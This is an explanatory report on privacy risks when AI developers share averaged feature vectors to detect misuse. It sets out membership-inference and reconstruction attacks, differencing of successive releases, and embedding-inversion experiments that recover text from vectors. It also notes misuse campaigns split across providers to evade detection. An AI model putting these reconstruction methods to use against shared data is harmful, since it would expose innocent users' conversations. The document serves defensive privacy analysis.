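# Can averaged feature vectors shared between AI developers expose their models?

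## What developers would share and what they want to keep secret

Companies that run large language models watch for customers who use them for fraud, hacking or other banned purposes. Each company sees only its own traffic, and privacy rules, contracts and competition make it hard to share customers' conversations with a rival. One possible compromise is to exchange numerical summaries. A language model turns every text it processes into long lists of numbers, called feature vectors. A developer could average the feature vectors from a batch of suspicious conversations and share only the average, and other developers could check whether they have seen something similar. AI developers are not known to have tried such an exchange, so evidence on whether the average would reveal the conversations, or facts about the model behind it, has to come from mathematics and from experiments on related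 systems.

### Campaigns spread over several providers

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes the problem of detecting distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The requests went through the developers' own programming interfaces, cloud providers, aggregators that resell access and obscure who the user is, and gray-market proxies known as transfer stations. When a provider blocked one path, software moved the traffic to another. According to the agencies, the companies split up their operations "to avoid single-point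 detection". One of the three immediate measures the agencies recommend is to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

Much of this traffic would look harmless to any one provider. The agencies list legal tasks, question answering and creative writing among DeepSeek's targets, and ordinary customers want these too. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade-press account, mentions other signs in the advisory: groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and new accounts that hit their usage limit at once. A summary of conversation topics would include none of these account details. It could show that two developers are receiving the same kind of request, but their investigators would still need account data to connect the senders.

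The problem is wider than distillation. An attacker can split a forbidden task into requests that each look innocent, send them to a model separately and combine the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who used language models at every step of fraudulent job applications. To see the scheme, the provider would have had to look across many users' requests. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector for part of this problem. It records each session as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each capability on an expert-written list, and adds up what a user has obtained over time. But it follows a single user ID and assumes that the attacker does not spread the work over several accounts, let alone several companies.

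There are already proposals for a body that could combine the evidence. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects, and information and incident sharing came second in importance. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as the paper discloses.) The paper suggests a dedicated sharing centre like those that banks and energy companies have, and methods such as anonymisation and aggregation that would let developers report incidents without exposing proprietary details of their models. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Homeland Security set one up, which would also pass on early warnings of coordinated campaigns. A mean vector is one thing developers might send to such a centre.

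### From a conversation to a mean vector

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, and the next layer computes new vectors from these. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes misuse detectors for Google's models that use the vectors from one layer in the middle of the model. A 500-token conversation yields 500 of these vectors, each with d numbers. Each detector is a probe, a small classifier trained to read the vectors and score the text for misuse.

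The d positions acquire their meanings during training, without anyone assigning them, and texts with related content tend to have vectors that point in related directions. The vectors can also hold information that a reader of the text would miss. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, cites earlier work in which simple classifiers used a model's internal vectors to detect whether the model represented a statement as true and whether someone had planted a hidden behaviour in the model. This information makes the vectors attractive for detection, but it is also a reason to be careful about sharing them.

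To compare conversations, a developer needs one vector for each. It can average over the tokens, take the last token's vector, or use a separate embedding model, which produces a single vector for a whole text. Call this whole procedure f, so that f(x) is the vector for conversation x. For a batch of n conversations, the mean vector is

m = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the batch. The developer adds the vectors position by position and divides by n.

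A toy example with three numbers per vector shows how the comparison would work. Developer A has flagged three conversations, with vectors (4, 1, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (3, 2, 3). Their mean is (3, 2, 1). Developer B has flagged two, with vectors (5, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 1). Their mean is (3, 3, 1). The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which multiplies them position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For A and B, the sum is 16 and the lengths are √14 and √19, so the similarity is about 0.98. A third developer whose mean is (0, 1, 4) has a similarity of only about 0.39 with A.

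Averaging makes the comparison more stable. If A and B compared single conversations instead, their six possible pairings would score from 0.46 to 0.97. However, a feature that all conversations share can inflate the similarity. If such a feature added 10 to each position in the vector of every text, harmless or not, the similarity between A and the unrelated third developer would rise from 0.39 to 0.98. Developers would have to agree on a baseline, such as the mean of ordinary traffic, and subtract it before comparing.

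### Own activations or a common encoder

The toy example assumed that all the developers use the same f. Whether they do is the most important choice in designing an exchange.

In one design, each developer computes the mean from the activations of its own deployed model. The model already produces these activations while it answers, and they can be very good at revealing misuse. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a model made by their employer, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test set, while a monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. This result comes from a single model, so it is not evidence that the activations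 of two models can be compared.

Developers generally cannot compare their mean vectors directly. Two models may use vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position represents different things in each model. Suppose developer B's model held the same information but with the sign of the first number reversed. Comparisons among B's own conversations would not change, but B's mean would become (−3, 3, 1), and its similarity with A's would fall from 0.98 to −0.12. The developers would need a translation between the two models, which they might fit on public texts that both models have processed. Fitting it would require releasing vectors for known texts, which would give more material to anyone who wants to study the models.

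In the other design, all developers run their flagged conversations through one public encoder, a model whose weights anyone can download, so their vectors are comparable from the start. Microsoft researchers Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) describe a similar system, *BinaryShield*, for services within one company that privacy rules stop from sharing the prompts used in attacks. Each service removes personal details from a flagged prompt, computes an embedding in the same way as the others, keeps only the sign of each number and flips some of the signs at random. Other services process their own logs identically and look for close matches. In tests the system reached 0.94 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches, against 0.77 for an older fingerprinting method. It shares a fingerprint for each prompt rather than an average, so this result does not carry over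 to mean vectors. However, the researchers added the extra steps because they consider plain embeddings unsafe to share, since others have reconstructed text from them, and that concern is also relevant to mean vectors.

If a developer computes its summary with a common encoder, the summary contains no activations from its own model. But every recipient then also has f, and can run a guessed conversation through the encoder to see how well it fits the published mean. A developer that uses its own model's activations can keep f secret, but sharing the summary then puts the model at risk.

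### The secrets

The first thing developers want to keep secret is the conversations in the batch, some of which will belong to innocent people. Gill and colleagues redact personal details partly because automated defences also flag harmless prompts. People's names were the most common personal detail in the flagged prompts they examined.

Developers also guard the source model's training data, which may include licensed or private text. They may not want rivals to know the model's size, its ancestry (the earlier model they started from) or the subjects of its fine-tuning (further training for a purpose). The weights, which are the numbers set during training, are the most valuable item because anyone who has them can run the model.

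What the misuse detector recognises is a different kind of secret, because the people being monitored could adapt if they learned it. SecureWorld reports that the agencies advise giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, since a warning would let them detect the measure and get around it. A leaked summary of flagged conversations could serve as that warning, and it can reveal quite directly what the detector recognises. The simplest probe, which Alfano and colleagues mention as a special case of their general scheme, computes a score w·h + b, where h is the feature vector and training fixes w and b. If h is the same vector that goes into the average m, the mean score of a batch is exactly w·m + b. The difference between the average vectors for flagged and ordinary traffic is then a rough guide to what the probe detects. Alfano and colleagues' own detector keeps a running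 memory of the conversation, so the relation would be looser.

| Secret | Mean of own activations | Mean from a common public encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the batch | Exposed mainly to those who have the model or can imitate it | Exposed to anyone who runs the encoder |
| Source model's training data | Possibly, through the activations | Only as far as the model's replies repeat it |
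| Size, ancestry, fine-tuning | Vector length can give the model's width; the rest is an open question | Only through the wording of replies |
| Weights | Possibly some information | No direct route |
| What the detector recognises | Yes, through the choice of conversations and the model's own features | Yes, through the choice of conversations |

### Who might attack, and with what knowledge

A rival that takes part in the exchange receives summaries legitimately. It has skilled staff, a large stock of public text and probably a customer account with the developer whose summary it wants to decipher. Through that account, it could send messages designed to trigger the other developer's detector, so that vectors for texts it knows end up in the batch.

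The coordinator, the body that compares or combines the summaries, may see more than any participant: who sent each summary, how many conversations it covers, and everything the same developer sent before. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post on joint training in which participants send model updates instead of their data, distinguishes two goals that also apply here, input privacy and output privacy. An exchange could achieve one without the other. Input privacy hides the individual contributions from whoever combines them, for instance by secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only a total. Output privacy limits what anyone can learn from the combined result.

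An outsider with a leaked copy may know neither the batch size nor the encoder. But if the outsider runs the campaign, it knows the exact text of its own prompts, which neither a rival nor the coordinator is likely to have.

A little extra information can be enough to undo the protection that averaging provides. Suppose a developer releases the mean feature vector m of three conversations on Monday, and on Tuesday releases the mean m′ of the same three plus a new one. Anyone who knows the batch sizes can compute 4m′ − 3m, which is the feature vector of the new conversation.

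### Five kinds of inference

The terms for these attacks come from research on databases and trained models, and they need some care when applied to a released average. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines most of them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the data behind a released result. A campaign operator might test whether one of its own prompts was in a leaked batch, and so learn that the developer had noticed it. The batch that the developer averaged is separate from the data on which it trained the model, so a conversation from yesterday can be in the batch even though the model never trained on it. Most recent studies are about training data, where the attacker sends queries to a finished model, and low success rates there would not show that a batch of fifty conversations is safe. The older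 work is closer to this case. NIST notes that the first such attacks, on genomic data, used released statistics and were called tracing attacks.

Reconstruction means recovering all or part of a record itself. For example, a coordinator might recover sentences from a flagged conversation. This line of research also began with published statistics. Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker could recover individual data from linear statistics, which include means. The US Census Bureau did a large study of the same risk and, as a result, adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census release. Differential privacy is a guarantee usually achieved by adding noise.

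Sources define model inversion differently. NIST describes it as an attack that recovers representative examples of a class from a trained model but cannot directly recover the training records. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between generic representations and concrete examples. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's behaviour, uses the term more broadly, for recovering private information tied to a record, including a single hidden attribute. Under both definitions, the attack usually targets the training data. For example, a rival would be performing model inversion if it used shared activations to generate text typical of the medical notes in the source model's training set. Papers on embeddings often use "inversion" to mean recovering the text that someone entered, which in this setting is reconstruction.

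Property inference reveals facts about a whole dataset or model rather than about individual records. A rival might infer from a series of mean vectors that a developer had fine-tuned its model on legal documents. The same kind of attack can target the batch, for example to estimate what share of the flagged conversations were in Russian. Developers intend to share some of this information, because a summary can't help them find a common campaign if nobody can infer the batch's subject from it. They therefore have to decide which properties they are willing to reveal.

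Model extraction recovers a model's weights, dimensions or behaviour from its outputs. It ranges in scale from reading the width of a rival's model off the length of its shared vector to the distillation campaigns in the advisory. Attackers normally extract a model by sending it queries of their choice, whereas the recipient of a mean vector gets a few numbers about inputs that someone else selected, unless it has managed to plant some. *SoK* classes extraction as a breach of the model's confidentiality rather than of anyone's privacy, but points out that a stolen copy can make membership inference and inversion possible. When developers share their own activations, their conversations are safer than with a public encoder only as long as outsiders lack f. An attacker who had extracted a good enough copy of the model could test guesses against every summary the developer had ever released.

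## Mathematical results on what an average reveals about its records

The theory of how to test a guessed conversation against a batch's average comes from genetics.

### One person in a pool of DNA

Studies of inherited disease compare patients with other people at several hundred thousand positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Many research groups published how common a variant at each position was among their patients, partly because such averages seemed to hide the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008) that individuals can be detected from these averages.

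Their method needs the person's genome, the averages for the pool, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position the person's value is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many copies of the variant they carry. Homer and colleagues measured how far this value was from the reference average and subtracted its distance from the pool's average. If the person's value is 1, the reference average 0.40 and the pool's average 0.41, the result is 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01. A single difference this small could easily be chance. But a contributor shifts the pool's average slightly towards their own value at every position, and across 500,000 positions these shifts add up to a clear signal.

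The researchers tested this on physical mixtures of DNA from people whose genomes were already on record. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors with no false positives. The largest mixtures held DNA from over 200 people, and some of the people identified had contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. Using 50,000 positions worked as well as using all 500,000.

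The test also responded to people who merely resembled a contributor. In mixtures of two people, the contributors' parents and children scored about midway between contributors and strangers. The measurements also had to be comparable. On one type of laboratory chip, the researchers had trouble identifying anybody until they put all the readings on a common scale.

The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by severely restricting access to such averages. In 2009 Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, analysed the statistical power of these tests to advise researchers on how many averages they could safely publish. Both groups assumed that the attacker had exact averages and a good picture of the population. The attack that Dwork, Smith and colleagues described in *Robust traceability from trace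 amounts* (2015) works even when the averages are distorted, by accident or on purpose, and can use a single reference person. The attacker multiplies the target's values by the released averages position by position, adds up the products, and does the same for the reference person. If the target's total is higher by a set margin, the attacker concludes that the target's record was included in the averages. The method is not specific to genes. Dwork and colleagues also proved a version for normally distributed numbers, which are closer to feature vectors, and concluded that "aggregation should not be assumed to provide privacy on its own".

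### The basic test

Suppose that a developer's n conversations are independent draws from a population of conversations whose mean vector is μ, and that the attacker knows μ. Suppose also that the attacker has whitened the vectors, which means rescaling and rotating them so that every position has variance 1 and no two positions are correlated. The attacker scores a candidate conversation with vector x by

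s = (x − μ)·(m − μ)

This multiplies the candidate's deviation from the population mean by the batch's deviation, position by position, and adds up the d products.

For an outsider, the two deviations are unrelated, so the score is 0 on average. Each position of x − μ has variance 1, and each position of m − μ has variance 1/n because averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. The sum of the d products has variance d/n, so the score has a standard deviation of √(d/n).

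If the candidate is in the batch, its own vector is part of m, and the score becomes

s = (1/n)|x − μ|² + (1/n) Σ (x − μ)·(xᵢ − μ)

where the sum runs over the other n − 1 members. The first term is d/n on average, since the squared length adds up d positions with variance 1. The second term behaves almost exactly like an outsider's score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about √(d/n). Membership therefore raises the score by d/n against a random scatter of √(d/n). The separation between members and outsiders is √(d/n) standard deviations.

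The table shows the separation for vectors of 4,096 numbers and the share of members the attacker would identify at two false-alarm rates, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Batch size n | Separation | Members caught at 1% false alarms | Members caught at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 38% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 4.6% | about 0.002% |
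| 100,000 | 0.2 | 1.7% | about 0.0003% |

The last column applies to an attacker with a long list of guesses, because a million wrong guesses would produce 10,000 false hits at the 1% rate. Even in that column, a batch of 100 offers little protection, but with a batch of 100,000 the attacker does hardly better than by guessing.

In a real exchange, the hardest of these assumptions to meet is probably that the attacker knows μ, the mean of the population that the batch comes from. Flagged conversations are not a sample of ordinary traffic. If a rival uses ordinary traffic as its reference, every conversation about phishing will score high against a phishing batch, whether or not it is a member, much as relatives did in the DNA mixtures. The rival then learns only the batch's subject. It would need a reference set of similar conversations to tell members from similar outsiders.

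### Which conversations are most exposed

The figures in the table are for a typical record. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out the risk for each record separately and found that it depends on the record's Mahalanobis distance from the population. This is a distance that takes the population's spread into account: a deviation of 3 counts for a lot in a position where most records are within 1 of the mean, and for little where they commonly differ by 10. If the positions are uncorrelated, its square is

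D² = Σ (xⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

where σⱼ is the standard deviation in position j. After whitening, D is simply the ordinary distance from μ.

Azize and Basu showed that, as d and n grow large together, the best possible test separates the two cases by D/√n standard deviations. The average of D² over the population is d, so the separation for a typical record is again √(d/n). A record with twice the typical D has twice the separation. In a batch of 1,000, an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms would detect such a record about 96% of the time, compared with 38% for a typical one. In simulations with n = 1,000 and d = 5,000, the researchers' predictions closely matched the measured success rates. Their proof assumes that the positions are independent, which is true of their simulated data but not of raw feature vectors.

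This distribution of risk is awkward for an exchange because an innocent conversation that a detector flagged by mistake may well be unlike the rest of the batch, and so among the easiest to identify.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, found the same geometry in trained models. In linear regression, the training records most exposed to membership inference are those that have a large Mahalanobis distance and that the model predicts poorly. For deep networks, the researchers computed a similar score from last-layer feature vectors, and it identified the highest-risk records better than the usual quick measures. They studied training data, so their success rates do not apply to released averages. But the result suggests that a developer could use distances between feature vectors to find the riskiest conversations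 in a batch and leave them out of the average.

Azize and Basu also analysed two defences. If the developer adds normally distributed noise with the same variance as the mean's sampling error, D²/n falls by half. For a typical record in a batch of 100, the separation drops from 6.4 to 4.5, and the attacker still identifies nearly 99% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. Useful protection requires more noise, and the section on protections covers methods for calibrating it.

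The other defence is to average only a random sample of the batch. According to Azize and Basu, using a random tenth of the records reduces D²/n to a tenth. For 1,000 flagged conversations, that would cut the share an attacker catches from 38% to 4.6%. The 4.6% looks too low, because the calculation adds up the evidence from each position as if the positions were independent, but all the numbers in a record enter the sample together or stay out together. If the developer averages 100 of the 1,000 conversations, the other 900 are protected, but the developer has released the mean of a batch of 100, and the attacker will find nearly all of those, which is nearly 10% of the flagged conversations.

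An attacker can also test with a record that is only similar to the real one. Another of Azize and Basu's theorems implies that this multiplies the separation by the cosine of the angle between the guess and the real record, with both measured from μ after whitening. At a cosine of 0.5, the separation for a batch of 100 is still 3.2. If a batch has k copies of the same prompt, the prompt's contribution to the mean, and therefore the separation, is k times as large. Ten copies among 1,000 conversations give a separation of about 20. Campaigns that work from templates would produce batches like this, so an operator with a leaked summary, a good reference set and the encoder could recognise its own prompts even in a fairly large batch.

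### What the attacker has to know

A real attacker has to estimate μ from reference vectors, and the developer may round the mean or add noise to it. Suppose that there are r reference vectors, and that the error in each released position has a standard deviation of α, in units of the records' own spread. The random variance in each position of the batch's deviation then rises from 1/n to 1/n + α² + 1/r, and the separation becomes

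√( d / (n + α²n² + n²/r) )

Dwork and colleagues proved that their attack works essentially when d is larger than n + α²n² + n²/r, ignoring constant factors.

By the formula, rounding hides a record as much as the other members of the batch do only if the rounding error is at least about 1/√n, the size of the mean's own sampling error. For a batch of 100, that is a tenth of the records' standard deviation, so rounding to three decimal places would do almost nothing. In simulated genetic data with 100 people and 5,000 positions, Dwork and colleagues could still detect members after rounding every average to a multiple of 0.1. They got a reliable signal with only about 25 reference people. With a single reference person, d has to be on the order of n², so vectors of 4,096 numbers would expose batches of a few dozen at most.

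These results assume that the attacker can whiten the vectors or that the positions are already independent. The positions in feature vectors are correlated, and the attacker may not know the correlations. If 16 of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 1,000 and the rest have a variance of 1, chance agreement along those 16 directions dominates the unwhitened score, so the separation for a batch of 100 drops from 6.4 to about 0.5. To avoid this, the attacker has to find the 16 directions and scale them down.

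Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, calculated how many reference samples this takes when the data are normally distributed. If the attacker knows neither the mean nor the covariance (the table of variances and correlations that whitening requires), they proved that an attack that works on all such populations needs at least on the order of n + α²n² reference samples, even to do slightly better than chance. A simple attack that first estimates the covariance works with on the order of d samples. An attacker who already knows the covariance needs far fewer, on the order of n or 1/α², whichever is smaller.

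If a batch has 100 records and its mean carries noise half as large as the records' spread, the attacker needs about 2,600 reference samples, ignoring constant factors. That is 26 times the batch size. Haghifam and colleagues point out that existing attacks use only about as many samples as the batch or training set holds, so privacy tests based on them may underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do. However, the lower bound is for an attack that must work for every possible covariance. A rival that has built similar models might guess some of the covariance structure and need fewer samples.

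These numbers are not much of an obstacle for developers who share a public encoder. A rival can quickly run a few thousand texts through the encoder, and the rival's own flagged conversations may be a fairly good sample of the right population.

A rival without the source model can't run the test, because it can't compute vectors for its candidate or the reference texts. It might learn something about the population from the developer's earlier summaries, since batch means scatter around μ in the same pattern as single conversations, only more tightly. But estimating the covariance this way would take on the order of 4,096 batches, or about 79 years of weekly releases. Even then, the rival would need a vector for the candidate, which would require a copy of the model, a good translation from its own model's vectors, or a planted conversation whose vector it could isolate.

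### Comparing successive releases

A planted conversation would be easiest to isolate if the developer updated its summaries one conversation at a time. The subtraction from the Monday and Tuesday example recovers the added record x from the old mean m and the new mean m′ for a batch of any size n, as long as the numbers are exact:

x = (n + 1)m′ − nm

Concealing the batch size n doesn't help much, because m′ − m equals (x − m)/(n + 1), which points from the old mean towards the new record x whatever n is. Once attackers have the vector of a single conversation, they can try to turn it back into text, as in the experiments in the next section.

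Rounding hinders this attack more than the basic test, because multiplying by n magnifies the rounding errors. Suppose the developer rounds each position of the average to the nearest 0.1 standard deviations of the records, then adds one conversation to a batch of 1,000. The new record typically moves each position by less than 0.001 standard deviations, so most positions round to the same value as before and the attacker can no longer calculate the record's vector from the averages.

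But the attacker can still check a guess at the new record. If the averages are spread over many rounding steps, about 33 of the 4,096 positions will be close enough to a boundary to round to a different value. The direction of each change shows whether the new record is above or below the old mean at that position. The right candidate will match practically all 33 directions. An unrelated candidate has about a one-half chance of matching each, so if the positions are independent, its chance of matching all 33 is about one in 8.6 billion. Preventing this would require much coarser rounding, which would begin to erase the differences that developers want to compare.

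A better remedy is to change more of the batch between releases. If the developer replaces k of the n conversations, then n(m′ − m) is the sum of the k new vectors minus the sum of the k old ones. The attacker then has to work with a mixture of 2k records instead of n, and the separation for a new conversation is about √(d/2k). Replacing 50 conversations out of 1,000 gives a separation of 6.4, the same as for a single release with a batch of 100, compared with 2.0 for either release alone. A rolling summary that changes a little each day therefore reveals much more than a single release with the same batch size. If successive batches share no records, subtracting the means gives the attacker nothing it couldn't learn from each mean separately.

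### Recovering a whole batch

Without a second release or a list of guesses, the mean does not determine the vectors that were averaged. In the toy example, Developer A's vectors (4, 1, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (3, 2, 3) had the mean (3, 2, 1). The vectors (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (3, 0, 3) have the same mean. In general, an attacker can choose any n − 1 vectors and find one more that gives the right mean, because there are only d equations for n × d unknown numbers.

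Real conversations produce only some of the possible vectors, which narrows down the sets of conversations that could have produced a given mean. But a mean can hold only a limited amount of text. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A conversation of 500 tokens takes about 8,000 bits to write down if the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the vector can hold about eight conversations. Text is predictable and compresses well, but even tenfold compression would raise the limit only to about 80. A mean of thousands of conversations therefore can't contain the full text of them all, although it may still reveal that a particular one is among them.

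A list of candidates changes the problem, because the attacker only has to find out which of them are in the batch. Put the candidates' vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The attacker then looks for weights w that satisfy

Aw = m

where the weight is 1/n for each member and 0 for everyone else. If the list includes every member and has no more than d candidates, and none of their vectors is a combination of the others, these equations have exactly one solution. With 4,096 dimensions and an exact mean, an attacker could sort a complete list of 4,000 candidates into members and outsiders by ordinary algebra, even if 2,000 of them were members. Rounding can spoil this when some of the vectors are nearly alike, as they would be for prompts from one template.

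A longer list allows many solutions, so the attacker needs a reason to prefer one. If only a few candidates can be members, almost all the weights must be 0, and compressed sensing methods can often find such a solution. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) tried this in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs* on a simple embedding, the sum of fixed vectors for the words in a text. The columns of A are the vectors for the whole vocabulary, and each weight is the number of times a word occurs. The researchers computed the sums for film reviews and for sentences from reviews, in 50 to 1,600 dimensions, and searched for the weights with the smallest total size that reproduced each sum.

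With enough dimensions, the researchers recovered the words almost perfectly. Word vectors trained on real text needed only half as many dimensions as random vectors. This advantage disappeared when the words were picked at random, and in 200 dimensions the trained vectors did worse than random ones. Training gives similar vectors to words that often occur together, and the researchers suggest that this makes the words of a real document easier to separate from the rest of the vocabulary. The method recovers which words occur and how often, but not their order.

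In Arora and colleagues' theory for random vectors, the number of dimensions needed to pick out the words in a text grows roughly in proportion to the number of words, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. If conversations' vectors behaved similarly, picking out 100 members from a list of a million candidates would take roughly 100 × ln(1,000,000), or about 1,400 dimensions, before constant factors, so a vector of 4,096 numbers might be enough. For 1,000 members, the same estimate is about 14,000 dimensions, more than that vector has.

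The experiment does not apply directly to the vectors that misuse detectors use. In the middle layers of a language model, a token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker cannot write down a fixed list of columns. The experiment would apply if a developer averaged the vectors that enter the first layer of a model that uses one fixed vector per token. Anyone with the table of those fixed vectors could then try to work out how often each token occurred in the batch. This might succeed for a short conversation. A hundred long conversations could easily use several thousand different tokens, too many for the method to separate in 4,096 dimensions.

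## Experiments on recovering text from single vectors

If a batch holds only one conversation, its mean is that conversation's vector. An attacker may also isolate a single vector by subtracting successive releases. Once a vector is isolated, averaging no longer protects it, and the conversation stays private only if nobody can turn the vector back into text. How hard this is depends on whether the vector came from a public encoder or from inside a developer's own model.

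### Guessing and correcting

An attacker who can run the encoder can check any guess at the text by embedding it and comparing the result with the target vector. A perfect match almost certainly means the guess is right, but there are far too many possible texts to try them all. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presented Vec2Text, a system trained to make good guesses.

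The researchers embedded five million Wikipedia passages with GTR, a public encoder, and trained a small language model to write a first guess at each passage from its embedding. A second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between the two, and the text of the guess, and writes a new version. The system embeds the new version and repeats the correction, up to 50 times.

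In one example, the target was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name and country but gave the wrong town and the date 11 August 1974. Its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target's. The second guess corrected the year and added that Gass was a painter and glass artist, which raised the similarity to 0.99. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the target exactly.

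With its best settings, which carry several candidate texts through each round, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. On ada-002, a commercial OpenAI encoder, it exactly recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but 8% of those of about 81 tokens. It still recovered most of the words in the longer passages, with a token F1 of 84 out of 100. Token F1 measures how well the recovered tokens match the originals, regardless of order. On collections with texts of about 128 tokens, the longest that Morris and colleagues tried, token F1 was between 52 and 65. A flagged conversation could easily be several times as long.

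An attacker may not need the exact text. Morris and colleagues also embedded the first 32 tokens of hospital notes to which other researchers had added invented patient names. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of these excerpts exactly, but it got the full name right in 89% of them.

The attacker has to keep running the encoder during the attack to embed each new guess. A corrector trained without the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52% for the corresponding version with that feedback. If the developers use a common public encoder, every recipient can run it.

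In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. They confirmed the main results, exactly recovering 94% of 32-token texts from GTR embeddings and 8.1% of texts of about 81 tokens from ada-002 embeddings. They could not check the 61% figure, because the model behind it was never released. In its place they tried the released model for texts of up to 128 tokens, which recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. An attacker may therefore need an inverter trained on texts of about the same length as the target texts. Recovery was also weaker than in the original study on several kinds of text that the inverter had not seen in training.

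However, the inverter could sometimes recover strings that it had little chance of guessing from context. Seputis and colleagues embedded individual passwords from a leaked list. The inverter for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. A password in the middle of a long conversation would be harder to recover, since the vector would also have to encode the rest of the conversation.

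Text can also be recovered from the vectors of newer commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, November 2026) trained Vec2Text on GTR and on encoders from OpenAI and Mistral, then tested it on 800 texts of each of five types, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Type of text | GTR | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
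|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates are probably well below what a determined attacker could achieve. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept a single candidate in each. In the original study, keeping several candidates raised exact recovery for GTR from 41% to 92%. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on much shorter texts, a mismatch like the one that hurt recovery in the reproduction. However, the health questions often follow stock patterns, which may have made them easier to guess. Training the inverter for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which any AI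 developer could afford.

### One method for every encoder

Vec2Text needs a new inverter for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which avoids this by using an ordinary language model to generate candidate texts and the encoder to choose between them.

The language model starts with the prompt "tell me a story" and writes one token at a time. At each step, ZSinvert extends each of 30 partial texts with its 30 most likely next tokens, embeds the 900 results, and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. Once it has a complete text, it prompts the language model to write a similar sentence and searches again. A correction model then compares the attempts and predicts the original. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on attempts for 400 documents from a single encoder, and it also improved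 the results for the three other encoders they tested.

ZSinvert is less precise than Vec2Text. Its token F1 on 32-token web passages was between 50 and 60, and its output often paraphrased the original. ZSinvert took about 90 seconds per passage on one graphics processor. For one encoder, token F1 stayed close to 50 as passage length varied from 16 to 128 tokens.

The researchers also tested ZSinvert on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the collapsed energy company, using the first 32 tokens of each and leaving out the correction model. Given the embedding of a message congratulating someone on a promotion to managing director, ZSinvert produced garbled congratulations that mentioned the promotion and "MD". GPT-4 judged that the reconstructions leaked information about 82% to 92% of the emails, depending on the encoder. This measure is generous because GPT-4 only had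 to decide whether a reconstruction leaked any information at all. But an investigator or a rival might learn a lot from a few correct words about an unknown conversation.

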